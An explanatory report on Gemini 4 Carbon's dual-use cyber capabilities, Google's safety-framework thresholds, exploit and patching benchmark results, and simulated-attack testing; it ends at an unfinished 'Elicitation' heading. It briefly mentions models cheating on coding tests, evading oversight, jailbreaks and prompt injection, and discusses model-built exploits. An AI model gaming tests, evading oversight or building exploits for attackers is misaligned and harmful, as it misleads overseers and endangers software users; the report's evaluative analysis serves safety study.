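# Safety evaluations and safeguards for Gemini 4 Carbon's dual-use cyber capabilities

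## Gemini 4 Carbon and why its cyber skills are dual-use

Gemini 4 Carbon is a large AI model from Google DeepMind. It writes and repairs software, and it can work as an agent, reading code, running programs and checking the results over many steps without a person directing each one. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, introduced it in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) as the company's strongest model, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". Long-horizon tasks take hours or days.

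Cybersecurity skill is dual-use, meaning it serves both defenders and attackers. A model that can find a weak point in a bank's software can find it for the bank or for a thief. Companies therefore put safeguards around such models, which are all the measures that stop people from misusing them. Google also calls these guardrails.

Google says that Carbon is better than earlier Gemini models at finding security flaws, judging whether an attacker could exploit them and writing fixes, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google's own teams have watched it track bugs through large codebases for days. For most coding and office work, Google still recommends Carbon's immediate predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, as *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) notes. Carbon uses more computation to explore a problem and check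 its own work, which helps when a fault runs through several parts of a program. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first on its general Intelligence Index, with 59 points, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), but three newer models ranked above it by 18 November, when the firm published *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Google released both Argon and Carbon in stages. Argon went to selected users first and reached paying users around 13 October 2026. On 28 October, Google announced Carbon for a subset of cyber defenders, with more partners to follow through its Fairwind Program, a limited-access scheme for governments and trusted organisations. *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that access through the programme would start later that week. Carbon became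 generally available on 10 November, so defenders had exclusive access for at most thirteen days.

### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

A hypothetical example shows what Carbon's security work involves. A company runs parcel lockers. When a courier puts a parcel in a locker, the system sends the customer a code to open it. The programmers meant each code to work once, but the software checks only that the code belongs to that locker, not whether the customer has already used it.

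That missing line is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that somebody could abuse. An exploit is a working way to abuse it. Here, an attacker could keep an old code, wait until the locker holds a stranger's parcel, and type the code in again. A patch is a change that removes the flaw, in this case by adding the line.

The missing line may do no harm, because another part of the system might wipe every code as soon as the door closes. In that case, the company can leave the flaw for the next routine update. Reading the door software alone won't show whether the flaw matters, so someone has to enter a code twice at a test locker and see whether the door opens. Security engineers call such a demonstration a proof of concept, an exploit that goes just far enough to show that the flaw is real.

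If the door opens, the company knows the problem is urgent and puts it ahead of the other suspected bugs on the list. The engineers can also test their patch by repeating the same steps and checking that the door stays shut. But a thief who gets hold of the demonstration can follow those steps to break into a locker without understanding the software. The danger continues after the patch is written, because the steps still work on any locker, in any station, that the company hasn't updated.

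Google says its cloud vulnerability researchers used Carbon to build proofs of concept for two bugs (Newzroom dot Africa, *Google makes Gemini 4 Carbon available to developers and enterprises*, 2026). The proofs showed that attackers could exploit both bugs, which helped Google reclassify them as critical. Google is withholding the details until it has finished responsible disclosure, the practice of privately telling a program's maintainers about a flaw and giving them time to fix it before anyone publishes it. The delay implies that the proofs would be as useful to an attacker as they were to Google.

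The difficulty of proving that a flaw can be exploited has sometimes protected software. On 21 October 2026, a week before the Carbon announcement, researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, described critical flaws that had been in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, for decades. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) reports that showing anyone could exploit them took a very long and complicated chain of steps, "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". Wiz credits AI with the discovery. If models make that sort of work routine, maintainers will learn sooner which old bugs are dangerous, but so will anyone else with a comparable model.

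Carbon improves on Argon most in exploiting flaws. Google DeepMind lists results for both models on three cybersecurity tests, and the widest gap is on ExploitGym, which concerns whether a flaw can be exploited. Argon scored 42.0% and Carbon 54.8%. The gaps on finding flaws and on fixing them are under five points each. The tests differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but Carbon's gains are not mainly in writing patches.

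Some security skills are more dual-use than others. Writing patches and secure code helps defenders far more than anyone else. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used agents built on Carbon to prove security guarantees for libsignal, the code library of the messaging service Signal. This work also helps defenders far more, because a proof that a certain kind of attack cannot succeed is of little use to an attacker, although a failed attempt at a proof may point to a flaw. The defensive and offensive uses of finding flaws and building exploits are harder to separate. A safeguard that refused all such help would deny proofs of concept to defenders as well as attackers, and both might well type the same request.

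Speed makes the dual-use problem worse. In July 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026), about an earlier and smaller security model, warned that AI agents were getting better at finding vulnerabilities faster than defenders could fix them. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably affecting the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Teams using Carbon in Wiz's Scan for Good programme found zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that have no patch yet, in under two hours, as Newzroom dot Africa also reports. Fixing a flaw and installing the fix on every affected machine usually takes much longer.

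Google's security leads said in a statement carried by Quartz (2026) that, "given the dual-use nature of this technology", they had chosen to deploy the July model in a way that would give defenders a head start.

### Three questions about one launch

Much of the coverage of Carbon treated three separate questions as one: what the model can do, what the released system will do for a stranger who asks for help with an attack, and who Google gives access to.

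Pogorelec and Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*, both report that Google ran the three outside cybersecurity tests on Carbon without guardrails. This makes sense for measuring capability, because when a model refuses to build an exploit, a tester can't tell whether it could have built one. But the resulting scores describe a system that ordinary customers never use. They are evidence of what would be at stake if the safeguards failed, but they don't measure how often the safeguards fail.

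General rankings are even weaker evidence of cyber skill. Artificial Analysis (2026) builds its Intelligence Index from nine tests of office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning, none of which is a cybersecurity test. A model could rank first on the index and be a mediocre attacker, or rank lower and be a strong one. The headline of Constantin's article mentions Carbon's first place alongside its restriction to defenders, which could lead readers to mistake the rank for the reason for the restriction.

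Carbon's safeguards determine what the released system will do for a stranger. Deutscher reported that they are an improved version of Argon's. They combine the model's training, real-time defences against misuse, resistance to prompt injection and monitoring of the model's reasoning. The launch post groups these together under safety, but they address different dangers. In a prompt injection, someone attacks the model's user by hiding instructions in a web page or file, which the model reads and obeys. Monitoring the reasoning is largely meant to catch a model doing things its developers never intended. Carbon's good results on prompt injection and its lower rate of cheating on coding tests are welcome, but they have little bearing on whether it will help a user who asks for a working exploit. That depends on its training to refuse and the real-time defences against misuse.

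Google DeepMind describes Argon as a model that should refuse harmful requests while "preserving legitimate, dual-use scientific research". The safeguards can therefore fail either by helping a criminal or by turning away a hospital's security team. A refusal rate on harmful requests measures only the first kind of failure.

Google's launch announcement was loosely worded about who could use Gemini 4 Carbon. On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers could use the model. Moon (2026) went a little further in the headline *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. In practice, consumers needed a Google AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the United States, and Keverenge found no date in Google's announcement for cheaper plans. In Google Search, only adults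 in supported countries could use the model, with daily limits. Developers and businesses needed a paid account.

Charging a hundred dollars a month is no substitute for vetting users. The price may deter the merely curious, but it is a small expense for a criminal group that hopes to extort a company. Developers could start for less, since they pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes. The introductory rate was $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Google had planned to double both rates on 1 December. Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) also promoted the model's "frontier performance in cybersecurity" as a selling point to all developers.

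The relative importance of the three answers therefore changed over time. Between 28 October and 10 November, Google could rely heavily on choosing its users, and the people best placed to find a hole in the safeguards were defenders it had picked. After 10 November, anyone with a payment card could try the same requests, so Google had to rely much more on the safeguards. The risk could change a good deal even if Carbon's underlying skill did not. On the day of the wider release, Newzroom dot Africa wrote that the guardrails for dual-use security tasks were still unclear.

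### The kinds of document

Answers to these questions are spread across several kinds of document with different purposes. A safety framework is a set of standing rules that a company publishes for all its strongest models. It specifies which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what the company will do if a model has them. Google's Frontier Safety Framework contains no findings about any one model because it applies to all of them.

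A safety report applies those rules to a particular model. It describes the tests, the results, the company's judgement of how close the model came to a dangerous level, and the safeguards put in place before release. A model card is shorter and broader. It describes the model, its intended uses, its results on the main tests and its known limits. Model cards often summarise a safety report, but readers will usually need the report itself to learn how the company ran its tests.

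Launch posts are announcements rather than any of these kinds, and the company chooses what goes into them. Most of the figures in the press coverage of Carbon come from Google's launch posts.

The fuller account of Google's safety work is about Argon. Even the safety section of Google DeepMind's page on Gemini 4 names only Argon, although the same page gives test scores for Carbon. Argon's results are probably a minimum for Carbon's attack skill, since Carbon did better on all three cybersecurity tests that Google lists for both. The Argon evidence is a weaker guide to Carbon's safeguards, because Google started from Argon's safeguards but then changed them, and they have to restrict a more capable model.

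## The capability thresholds Google tests against

Google compares a model's cyber capabilities with a threshold set in advance to decide whether the model needs special precautions. The main thresholds in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, are critical capability levels (CCLs). A CCL is a level of capability at which, without mitigation, a frontier model or system "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so.

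Google has only one CCL for cyber attack, called cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much more harm an attacker could do with the model than without it, and Google measures it against a world with no generative AI. So Carbon's uplift stays the same even if a rival company already sells a model that builds exploits just as well.

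Google's definition doesn't put a figure on "severe scale", and Google doesn't specify who the attacker is. By contrast, its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons concerns people with low to medium resources. The attacker's identity matters because a gang that has never written an exploit would gain very different things from the same model than a state intelligence service would. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, lists attackers' skill, from novices to advanced hacking groups, among the assumptions that a company should address.

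Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs), which sit below the CCLs. At a TCL, a model without mitigation may pose a "heightened risk of significant but not severe levels of harm". Google added them to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Google set one TCL for CBRN and another for a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight, but none for cyber. A model that helped criminals carry out damaging but not severe attacks might therefore reach no formal threshold.

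Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL to give early warning that its models may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Alert thresholds differ from TCLs, which mark a lower degree of harm than CCLs.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes. Google can use scores, along with expert judgement, to decide whether a model has crossed an alert threshold or reached a CCL. But the framework doesn't tie the cyber CCL to a specific score, so Carbon's ExploitGym score alone doesn't show whether the model has reached it.

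### From threat model to release decision

Google's risk process has five steps, beginning with risk identification. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes this step for cyber attacks. Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms, and split each into seven phases, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's final goal. One or two experts per case estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of the phase AI could foreseeably automate.

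Under this approach, uplift depends largely on how much a model reduces the cost of an attack. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $200,000 to build the exploit. A model that automates half of the exploit work saves the attacker $100,000, or a tenth of the total, before subtracting the cost of running the model. If building the exploit accounted for most of the total, the same model would save far more. A better score at building exploits therefore means more uplift only to the extent that exploits account for the cost of serious attacks.

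Google next assesses inherent risk, which is the risk without any safeguards. It does so before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, mainly through "early warning evaluations", which test for dangerous capabilities relevant to the attacks it has studied. It tries to give the model the tools and computing power that a real attacker might add. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk.

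Google may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers, if its internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google was already rolling Argon out to selected defenders by 1 October 2026. Google published its threshold finding on 13 October. It may well have finished the assessment before the rollout, but the exception could have allowed it to release the model first.

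The third step is mitigation. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google estimates how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If Google decides that the CCL is still distant and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also means that Google can adjust its own warning criteria.

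In the fourth step, Google assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. In the last step, it decides whether to accept that risk. If a model has reached no TCL or CCL, Google deems the risk acceptable. If the model has reached one for misuse, Google can accept the risk only if it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level and that it is protecting the model well enough against theft.

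The decision belongs to what Google calls "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, considers the new version of the framework a real improvement overall. But it notes that Google doesn't specify who can block a release, what happens when internal teams disagree, or when it would bring in outside experts.

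### What reaching the cyber CCL requires

Google recommends Security Level 2+ for any model at the cyber CCL. This standard is meant to stop anyone from stealing or tampering with the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and runs on. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model's full capabilities.

The standard starts from Security Level 2 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures may include background checks, simulated attacks by skilled teams and round-the-clock incident response. These additions are the main change for cyber since version 3.0 of September 2025, in which Google recommended Level 2 alone. The definition of the cyber CCL did not change.

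Google accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model. It argues that stronger security would probably hinder innovation too much to be worthwhile, because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft. That argument depends on defenders adapting quickly, yet Google's own security leads warned in July 2026 about AI agents outpacing defenders. Google may also decide that a level of security other than the recommended one is adequate, for instance if it matches the protection of similar models.

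For deployment, Google must develop safeguards against the dangerous capability, test how well they hold up and assess the remaining risk. It must also make a safety case, a checkable argument that it has reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. The governance body must approve all of this before an external release. For misuse risks such as cyber attack, these deployment rules don't cover use inside Google.

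Google has no pass mark and can weigh how often the model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around the safeguards), how many people will have access, how often criminals have tried to misuse similar models, and what other companies offer. If a rival's public model is equally capable and less protected, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk, even though the rival doesn't reduce the uplift Google's model provides.

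The framework therefore doesn't require Google to keep a model at the cyber CCL from the public or give it to defenders first. Google could have released Carbon to everyone on 28 October if it had an adequate safety case. Restricting access for a period can support a safety case, because small private releases usually carry less risk, but the framework lets Google decide whether to do so.

### The cyber findings, model by model

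Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to reach the cyber alert threshold. Google found that later models stayed below the Critical Capability Level (CCL) until Argon.

| Model | Published | Google's finding on cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Above the alert threshold, below the CCL |
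| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Above the alert threshold, below the CCL |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Above the alert threshold, below the CCL |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Below the CCL after extra cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Below the CCL after extra cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Above the alert threshold, below the CCL |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Unlikely to be at the CCL, judging from 3.7 Flash |
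| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Google could not rule out that it was at the CCL |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the company's strategy as a "safety buffer". If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing won't reach the CCL. By August 2025, Google could no longer assume this for cyber, so it needed a separate argument that each later strong model was still below the CCL.

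Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's older set, which put it above the alert threshold. Google argued that it still fell short of the CCL because it could not complete any of 13 new, harder simulated attacks from start to finish. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable, but Google judged that its uplift also fell short of the CCL. Google also tested 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation. When Google accounted for the cost of that computation, the model did considerably worse in this mode than without it.

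Google assessed several of the smaller Flash models by comparing them with other Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) report that Google judged neither model materially more capable than 3.1 Pro in the areas the framework covers. It ran additional cyber tests on both because earlier models had crossed the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) explains that Google relied on the results for 3.7 Flash, again because it found no material increase in capability. Such comparisons work when the new model is no more dangerous than the old one, but they can't show that a clearly stronger model is safe.

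On 13 October 2026, Google reported that it could not rule out that Argon had reached the cyber CCL. Dragan and Popa's post on the company's approach to the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), came out the same day. The CBRN chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both a CCL and a TCL, but the cyber chapter covers only the CCL, so Google had no intermediate cyber level at which to place Argon.

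Google is not known to have said anything about Carbon's own level while only defenders had access to the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index whose latest entry is dated 5 November, includes a card for Argon but none for Carbon. That date is eight days after Google announced Carbon and five days before it opened the model to paying users, so a card published with the wider release would have come too late for that version of the index. The Argon finding is therefore the nearest evidence about Carbon's level, though it is indirect.

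Whether Carbon needed its own full assessment depends partly on how Google built it. Under the framework, two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. If Carbon is a new model, Google had to assess it before its first external release, unless the exception for low-risk releases applied. If Carbon is a version of Argon, Google had to consider whether the improvement undermined its reasons for accepting Argon's risk. Carbon's large gain over Argon on ExploitGym seems to be a good reason to consider this.

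### What "cannot rule out" means

Google explained the label "cannot rule out being at the CCL" in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, almost a year before applying it to Argon. When deciding whether a model may have reached a CCL, Google DeepMind adds a safety margin for uncertainty, including from the limits of its tests and of its understanding of how attacks would happen. If it still can't exclude that the model has reached the CCL, it gives the model this label and will "mitigate accordingly".

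Google seems to use "can't rule out" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it can apply to almost anything. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) rules out the CBRN CCL "with reasonable confidence", even though some experts had obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both harmful scenarios tested. Google reached this conclusion because average scores were modest and the model needed explicit steering from experts to produce certain details. Google can therefore rule out a CCL despite quite worrying evidence. If it applies a similar standard to cyber, its failure to rule one out for Argon is a more serious finding than the phrase suggests.

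Version 3.1 doesn't make clear whether the label brings the same obligations as a finding that a model has reached the CCL. Its rules for accepting risk cover models that have reached a CCL and models that have not, with no separate rule for undecided cases. The phrase "mitigate accordingly" suggests that Google treats an undecided case as if the model had reached the CCL, but it comes from a report written under version 3.0.

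Gemini 2.5 Deep Think offers a precedent. In August 2025, Google said it needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the CBRN CCL. It released the model with extra safeguards and an internal safety case, and Google's security already met the level it recommended for that CCL. Google therefore took on the main duties attached to the CCL without finding that the model had reached it. Leaving the status undecided could still affect what Google tells governments. Google aims to share information with the authorities if it assesses that a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A model with an undecided status might not meet that description, although a model with adequate safeguards wouldn't either.

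A model can also lose the label, as Deep Think did. By November 2025, Google had concluded after more analysis that the model had not reached the CBRN CCL. In the meantime, it had adopted version 3.0 of the framework, which redefined that CCL. Under the new version, which Google considered better matched to real-world harm, the later Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the CBRN alert threshold. A model's status can therefore change because of new evidence or because Google has changed the definition.

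For Argon, the most persuasive evidence for a reversal would be the model repeatedly failing at realistic attacks, even after testers had made a serious effort to get its best performance. Google made roughly this argument that Gemini 3 Pro was below the cyber CCL. Evidence that the model speeds up only the cheap parts of an attack would also help. A few months without serious attacks after release would be much weaker evidence, because the safeguards might be what kept attackers from using the model's full ability. Conversely, a serious real attack that Argon had made much cheaper would be strong evidence that it had reached the CCL.

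If Carbon can do everything relevant to an attack that its predecessor Argon can, at a similar cost, then Carbon is at least as likely to have reached the CCL. Google could hardly conclude that Carbon is below the CCL while leaving open whether Argon has reached it, unless it had better evidence or a new definition. Cost is the main complication, because Carbon uses more computation than Argon and Google considers running costs when it assesses uplift. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode shows that extra computation doesn't always improve results enough to justify its cost. But a criminal group attacking a rich target might not care much about the expense.

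This makes it sensible to treat Carbon as possibly at the CCL, but it doesn't show that Carbon is there, since a large improvement on a benchmark may not make the most resource-intensive parts of real attacks any easier.

The best argument for the "cannot rule out" standard is precautionary. Tests can miss abilities that a determined attacker would find, and if Google waited for proof that a model was dangerous, it would be waiting until someone had used the model to do damage. Treating a dangerous model as harmless could lead to a severe attack, which is worse than refusing some defenders' legitimate requests because a fairly harmless model was treated as dangerous.

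A sceptic could accept all of that and still object that Google has avoided making a finding. The phrase could describe a model with a 10% or a 90% chance of being at the CCL. It is also very hard to prove wrong, because Google could defend it whether or not the model turns out to be at the CCL. Google gets credit for caution without having to say that it is selling a model capable of severe harm.

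In Google's defence, a percentage would suggest more precision than the threshold can support, because "severe scale" has no figure attached. If Google follows its own precedent, the label also requires it to build safeguards and argue that they are good enough. In the Deep Think case, Google reached an answer in about three months.

The phrase is harder to defend as a way of telling outsiders how risk is changing. Google has only one cyber CCL, so there is no higher level for a model that might already have reached it. Argon and a much stronger successor could carry the same label and face the same formal duties. The precautionary approach can still work, but only if Google requires a stronger safety case as the models improve, because one that was just good enough for Argon might not be good enough for Carbon.

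## What the cyber capability tests measured

Google has published two kinds of evidence about how well its Gemini 4 models could carry out cyber attacks. Carbon and Argon both have scores on three benchmarks built mostly by outsiders. Google also ran its own simulated attacks and announced Argon's result.

### The three outside benchmarks

SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) built it at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign from 344 real vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed. Of these, 207 come from the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, the parts of the browsers that run code from web pages. The other 137 come from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

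For each task, the testers give the model the old source code and tell it which part to search and what type of flaw to look for. The model then has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the flaw. This is easier than searching unfamiliar software from scratch, because real bug hunters don't usually know that there is a flaw to find.

A crash counts only if it came from the intended flaw rather than some other bug. The graders run the input on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the software, and an AI judge decides whether the crash counts. When Lee and colleagues checked the judge, 99.1% of the solutions it accepted were correct, and it accepted 97.2% of the correct ones. A correct solution crashes the software but doesn't give anyone control of the computer.

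*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers that next step with 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. Academics at four institutions designed the benchmark. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic commented on the design and helped run some of the experiments, and some of their staff are co-authors.

The model starts with the source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs the attacker's own commands. To prove that the exploit works, the model must read a secret string, called a flag, stored where only such an exploit could reach it. An AI judge then checks that the model used the assigned flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 tasks but got credit for only 120. The other 90 exploits didn't use the assigned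 flaw, though they would be just as useful to a real attacker.

CWE-bench tests how well models patch security flaws. Collinear AI (2026), a company that sells tests and training material to AI developers, launched it in September with 100 tasks covering 54 types of weakness. The company adds known kinds of flaw to well-known open-source programs in ways that a model can't fix simply by remembering a published patch. The score is the share of tasks that a model solves on a single try. In one task, three of four leading agents got no credit because they repaired the documented routes to a flaw but missed a new one. This scoring is strict but realistic, since an attacker could still use the route they missed.

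### Carbon's scores

Google DeepMind lists the following results for its own models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two Claude models from Anthropic. A dash means Google DeepMind gives no score.

| Model | SEC-bench Pro (finding) | ExploitGym (exploiting) | CWE-bench (patching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 88.2% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.4% | 42.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.4% | 42.4% | 68.0% |
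| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 34.5% | 67.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 58.0% |

*Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's claim that Carbon beats its rivals, which holds for every score in the table. Carbon soon lost its lead on SEC-bench Pro, where Google DeepMind now lists 90.5% for its own later model, Gemini 4 Neon, and 88.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Neon also scored 70.7% on a second version of CWE-bench, but that score isn't directly comparable with Carbon's 71.0%.

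Scores on these tests have risen quickly. When Wang and colleagues published ExploitGym in May 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks, or 17.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 12, or 1.3%. The best score on SEC-bench Pro in its original paper was 58.4%, and Collinear AI's best at launch was 47%. Differences in how each company ran the tests could explain some of the rise, but probably not most of the difference between 1.3% and 54.8%.

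Chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. CWE-bench had 100 tasks at launch, so Carbon's lead over Argon is about three tasks. If the tasks are a random sample and the two models' results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 13 percentage points for CWE-bench and about five for each of the other two benchmarks. Carbon's gain of 4.8 points on SEC-bench Pro is borderline, while its gain of 12.8 points on ExploitGym is far too large to be chance. The real margins are probably somewhat narrower, because both models presumably faced the same tasks.

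The small gain in patching is a little surprising given Google's claim, reported by Pogorelec, that Carbon generated secure code more than twice as often as Argon in internal tests. The results could both be right, because writing new code without flaws is a different task from repairing old code.

### Which improvement matters more

Carbon's ExploitGym score is about 30% higher than Argon's. Its SEC-bench Pro score is only 6% higher, but its failure rate there is 11.8%, about 29% lower than Argon's 16.6%. If Google ran every task, the 30% increase represents about 115 more working exploits (492 rather than 377), while the 29% drop in failures represents only 16 or 17 more flaws found.

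Different figures matter to defenders and attackers. A defender has to close every hole, so a 29% cut in the flaws a model misses is valuable. An attacker usually needs just one way in and cares about how many exploits work.

Most attacks on software require both finding a flaw and exploiting it. Argon was already good at finding flaws, and a rough calculation shows that exploiting them was its bottleneck. If the benchmark rates applied to the same set of flaws and the two steps were independent, Argon would find and exploit 0.834 × 0.420, or 35%, of the flaws, and Carbon would find and exploit 0.882 × 0.548, or 48%. Giving Argon only Carbon's skill at finding flaws would raise its figure to 37%, whereas giving it only Carbon's skill at exploiting them would raise it to 46%. These figures aren't forecasts, because the benchmarks use different tasks.

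The ExploitGym gain therefore probably matters more for the risk of attack. This is uncertain mainly because flaws differ so much in value, and neither benchmark weights its tasks by value. One new flaw in a popular browser could be worth more to a criminal than dozens of exploits for obscure programs.

It is also unclear how many of the exploits would work outside the test. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences found on modern computers, such as putting a program's data at unpredictable places in memory. When they repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview's 157 exploits fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's 120 fell to 21. Google DeepMind's table doesn't show whether the defences were on for Carbon, or how much time and how many tries the model had. If they were off, many of Carbon's exploits might fail on a well-configured machine.

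### What testing without guardrails shows

Because the safeguards were off during testing, the scores show what Carbon could do for a vetted defender, someone who had stolen the model's weights, or a user with a jailbreak that didn't reduce its abilities.

An ordinary customer might get far less. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second-best model in the original ExploitGym tests, but it made no progress towards an exploit on any task when Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default safety filters back on and used their usual prompts. Google's filters could be better or worse than OpenAI's.

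Switching off filters doesn't always remove the refusals a model learned in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks even though the testers had special research access. If Carbon also refused some tasks, its score slightly understates its skill.

Nor do the benchmarks measure uplift, because a skilled attacker might have solved many of the same tasks without the model.

### Google's simulated attacks

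Google's own tests come closer to a whole attack. According to its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind studied real attacks and identified four skills that attackers need: researching a target, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. It then worked with an outside partner to build two sets of challenges. Each challenge in the older set tests one difficult step, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw, while each one in the newer set simulates an attack from start to finish. In the newer set, the model might have to research the target, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit a second flaw.

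During a test, the model can run commands and scripts and search the web, and the surrounding software prompts it to plan and revise its plans. Google has the model attempt each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counts the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 simulated attacks. Eleven months later, Dragan and Popa reported that Argon had solved 12 out of 12. The totals differ, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Even so, Argon's result meant that Google could no longer make the argument it had made for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google concluded that it couldn't rule out that Argon was at the cyber level.

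The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on multi-step attack simulations, so the pattern isn't limited to Google's models.

A perfect score on the 12 tasks doesn't show that Argon always succeeds. If a model can solve a fraction *p* of all tasks like these, and the 12 tasks are independent, its chance of solving all 12 is *p*¹². For a model that solves 78% of such tasks, that chance is about 5%, so the perfect score supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that Argon's true success rate is above about 78%. It can't support a much stronger claim, because a model with a true rate of 90% would get a perfect score 28% of the time.

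The 78% also depends on what counts as a success. If Google used the same rule for Argon as for Gemini 3 Pro, the 78% is the chance of solving a challenge at least once in many attempts. With ten attempts per challenge, a model that succeeded 14% of the time per attempt would reach 78%. With 200 attempts, it would need a success rate of less than 1%. Argon may have succeeded much more often per attempt, but the 12 out of 12 result doesn't show whether it did.

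The tasks may not be fully independent either. If the same designers built them all, some of the attacks may rely on similar tricks, and a model that has learned one trick could solve several challenges with it. If the 12 tasks were equivalent to only four independent ones, the same calculation would give a lower limit of 47% instead of 78%.

If Google gave Carbon the same 12 challenges, Carbon could at best match Argon's perfect score, even if it were far more capable. Anthropic had a similar problem when it released Mythos Preview, because no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model's abilities. It later used ExploitGym, which still leaves plenty of room for higher scores, since Carbon fails 45% of the tasks. Some of the flaws in those tasks may be impossible to exploit, so the highest possible score is unknown.

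Google could learn more from its existing challenges by reporting how many attempts each success took, or how much it cost. If Argon needed 50 attempts to solve a challenge and Carbon needed two, the difference would be important, but both would count as having solved it.

### Elicitation

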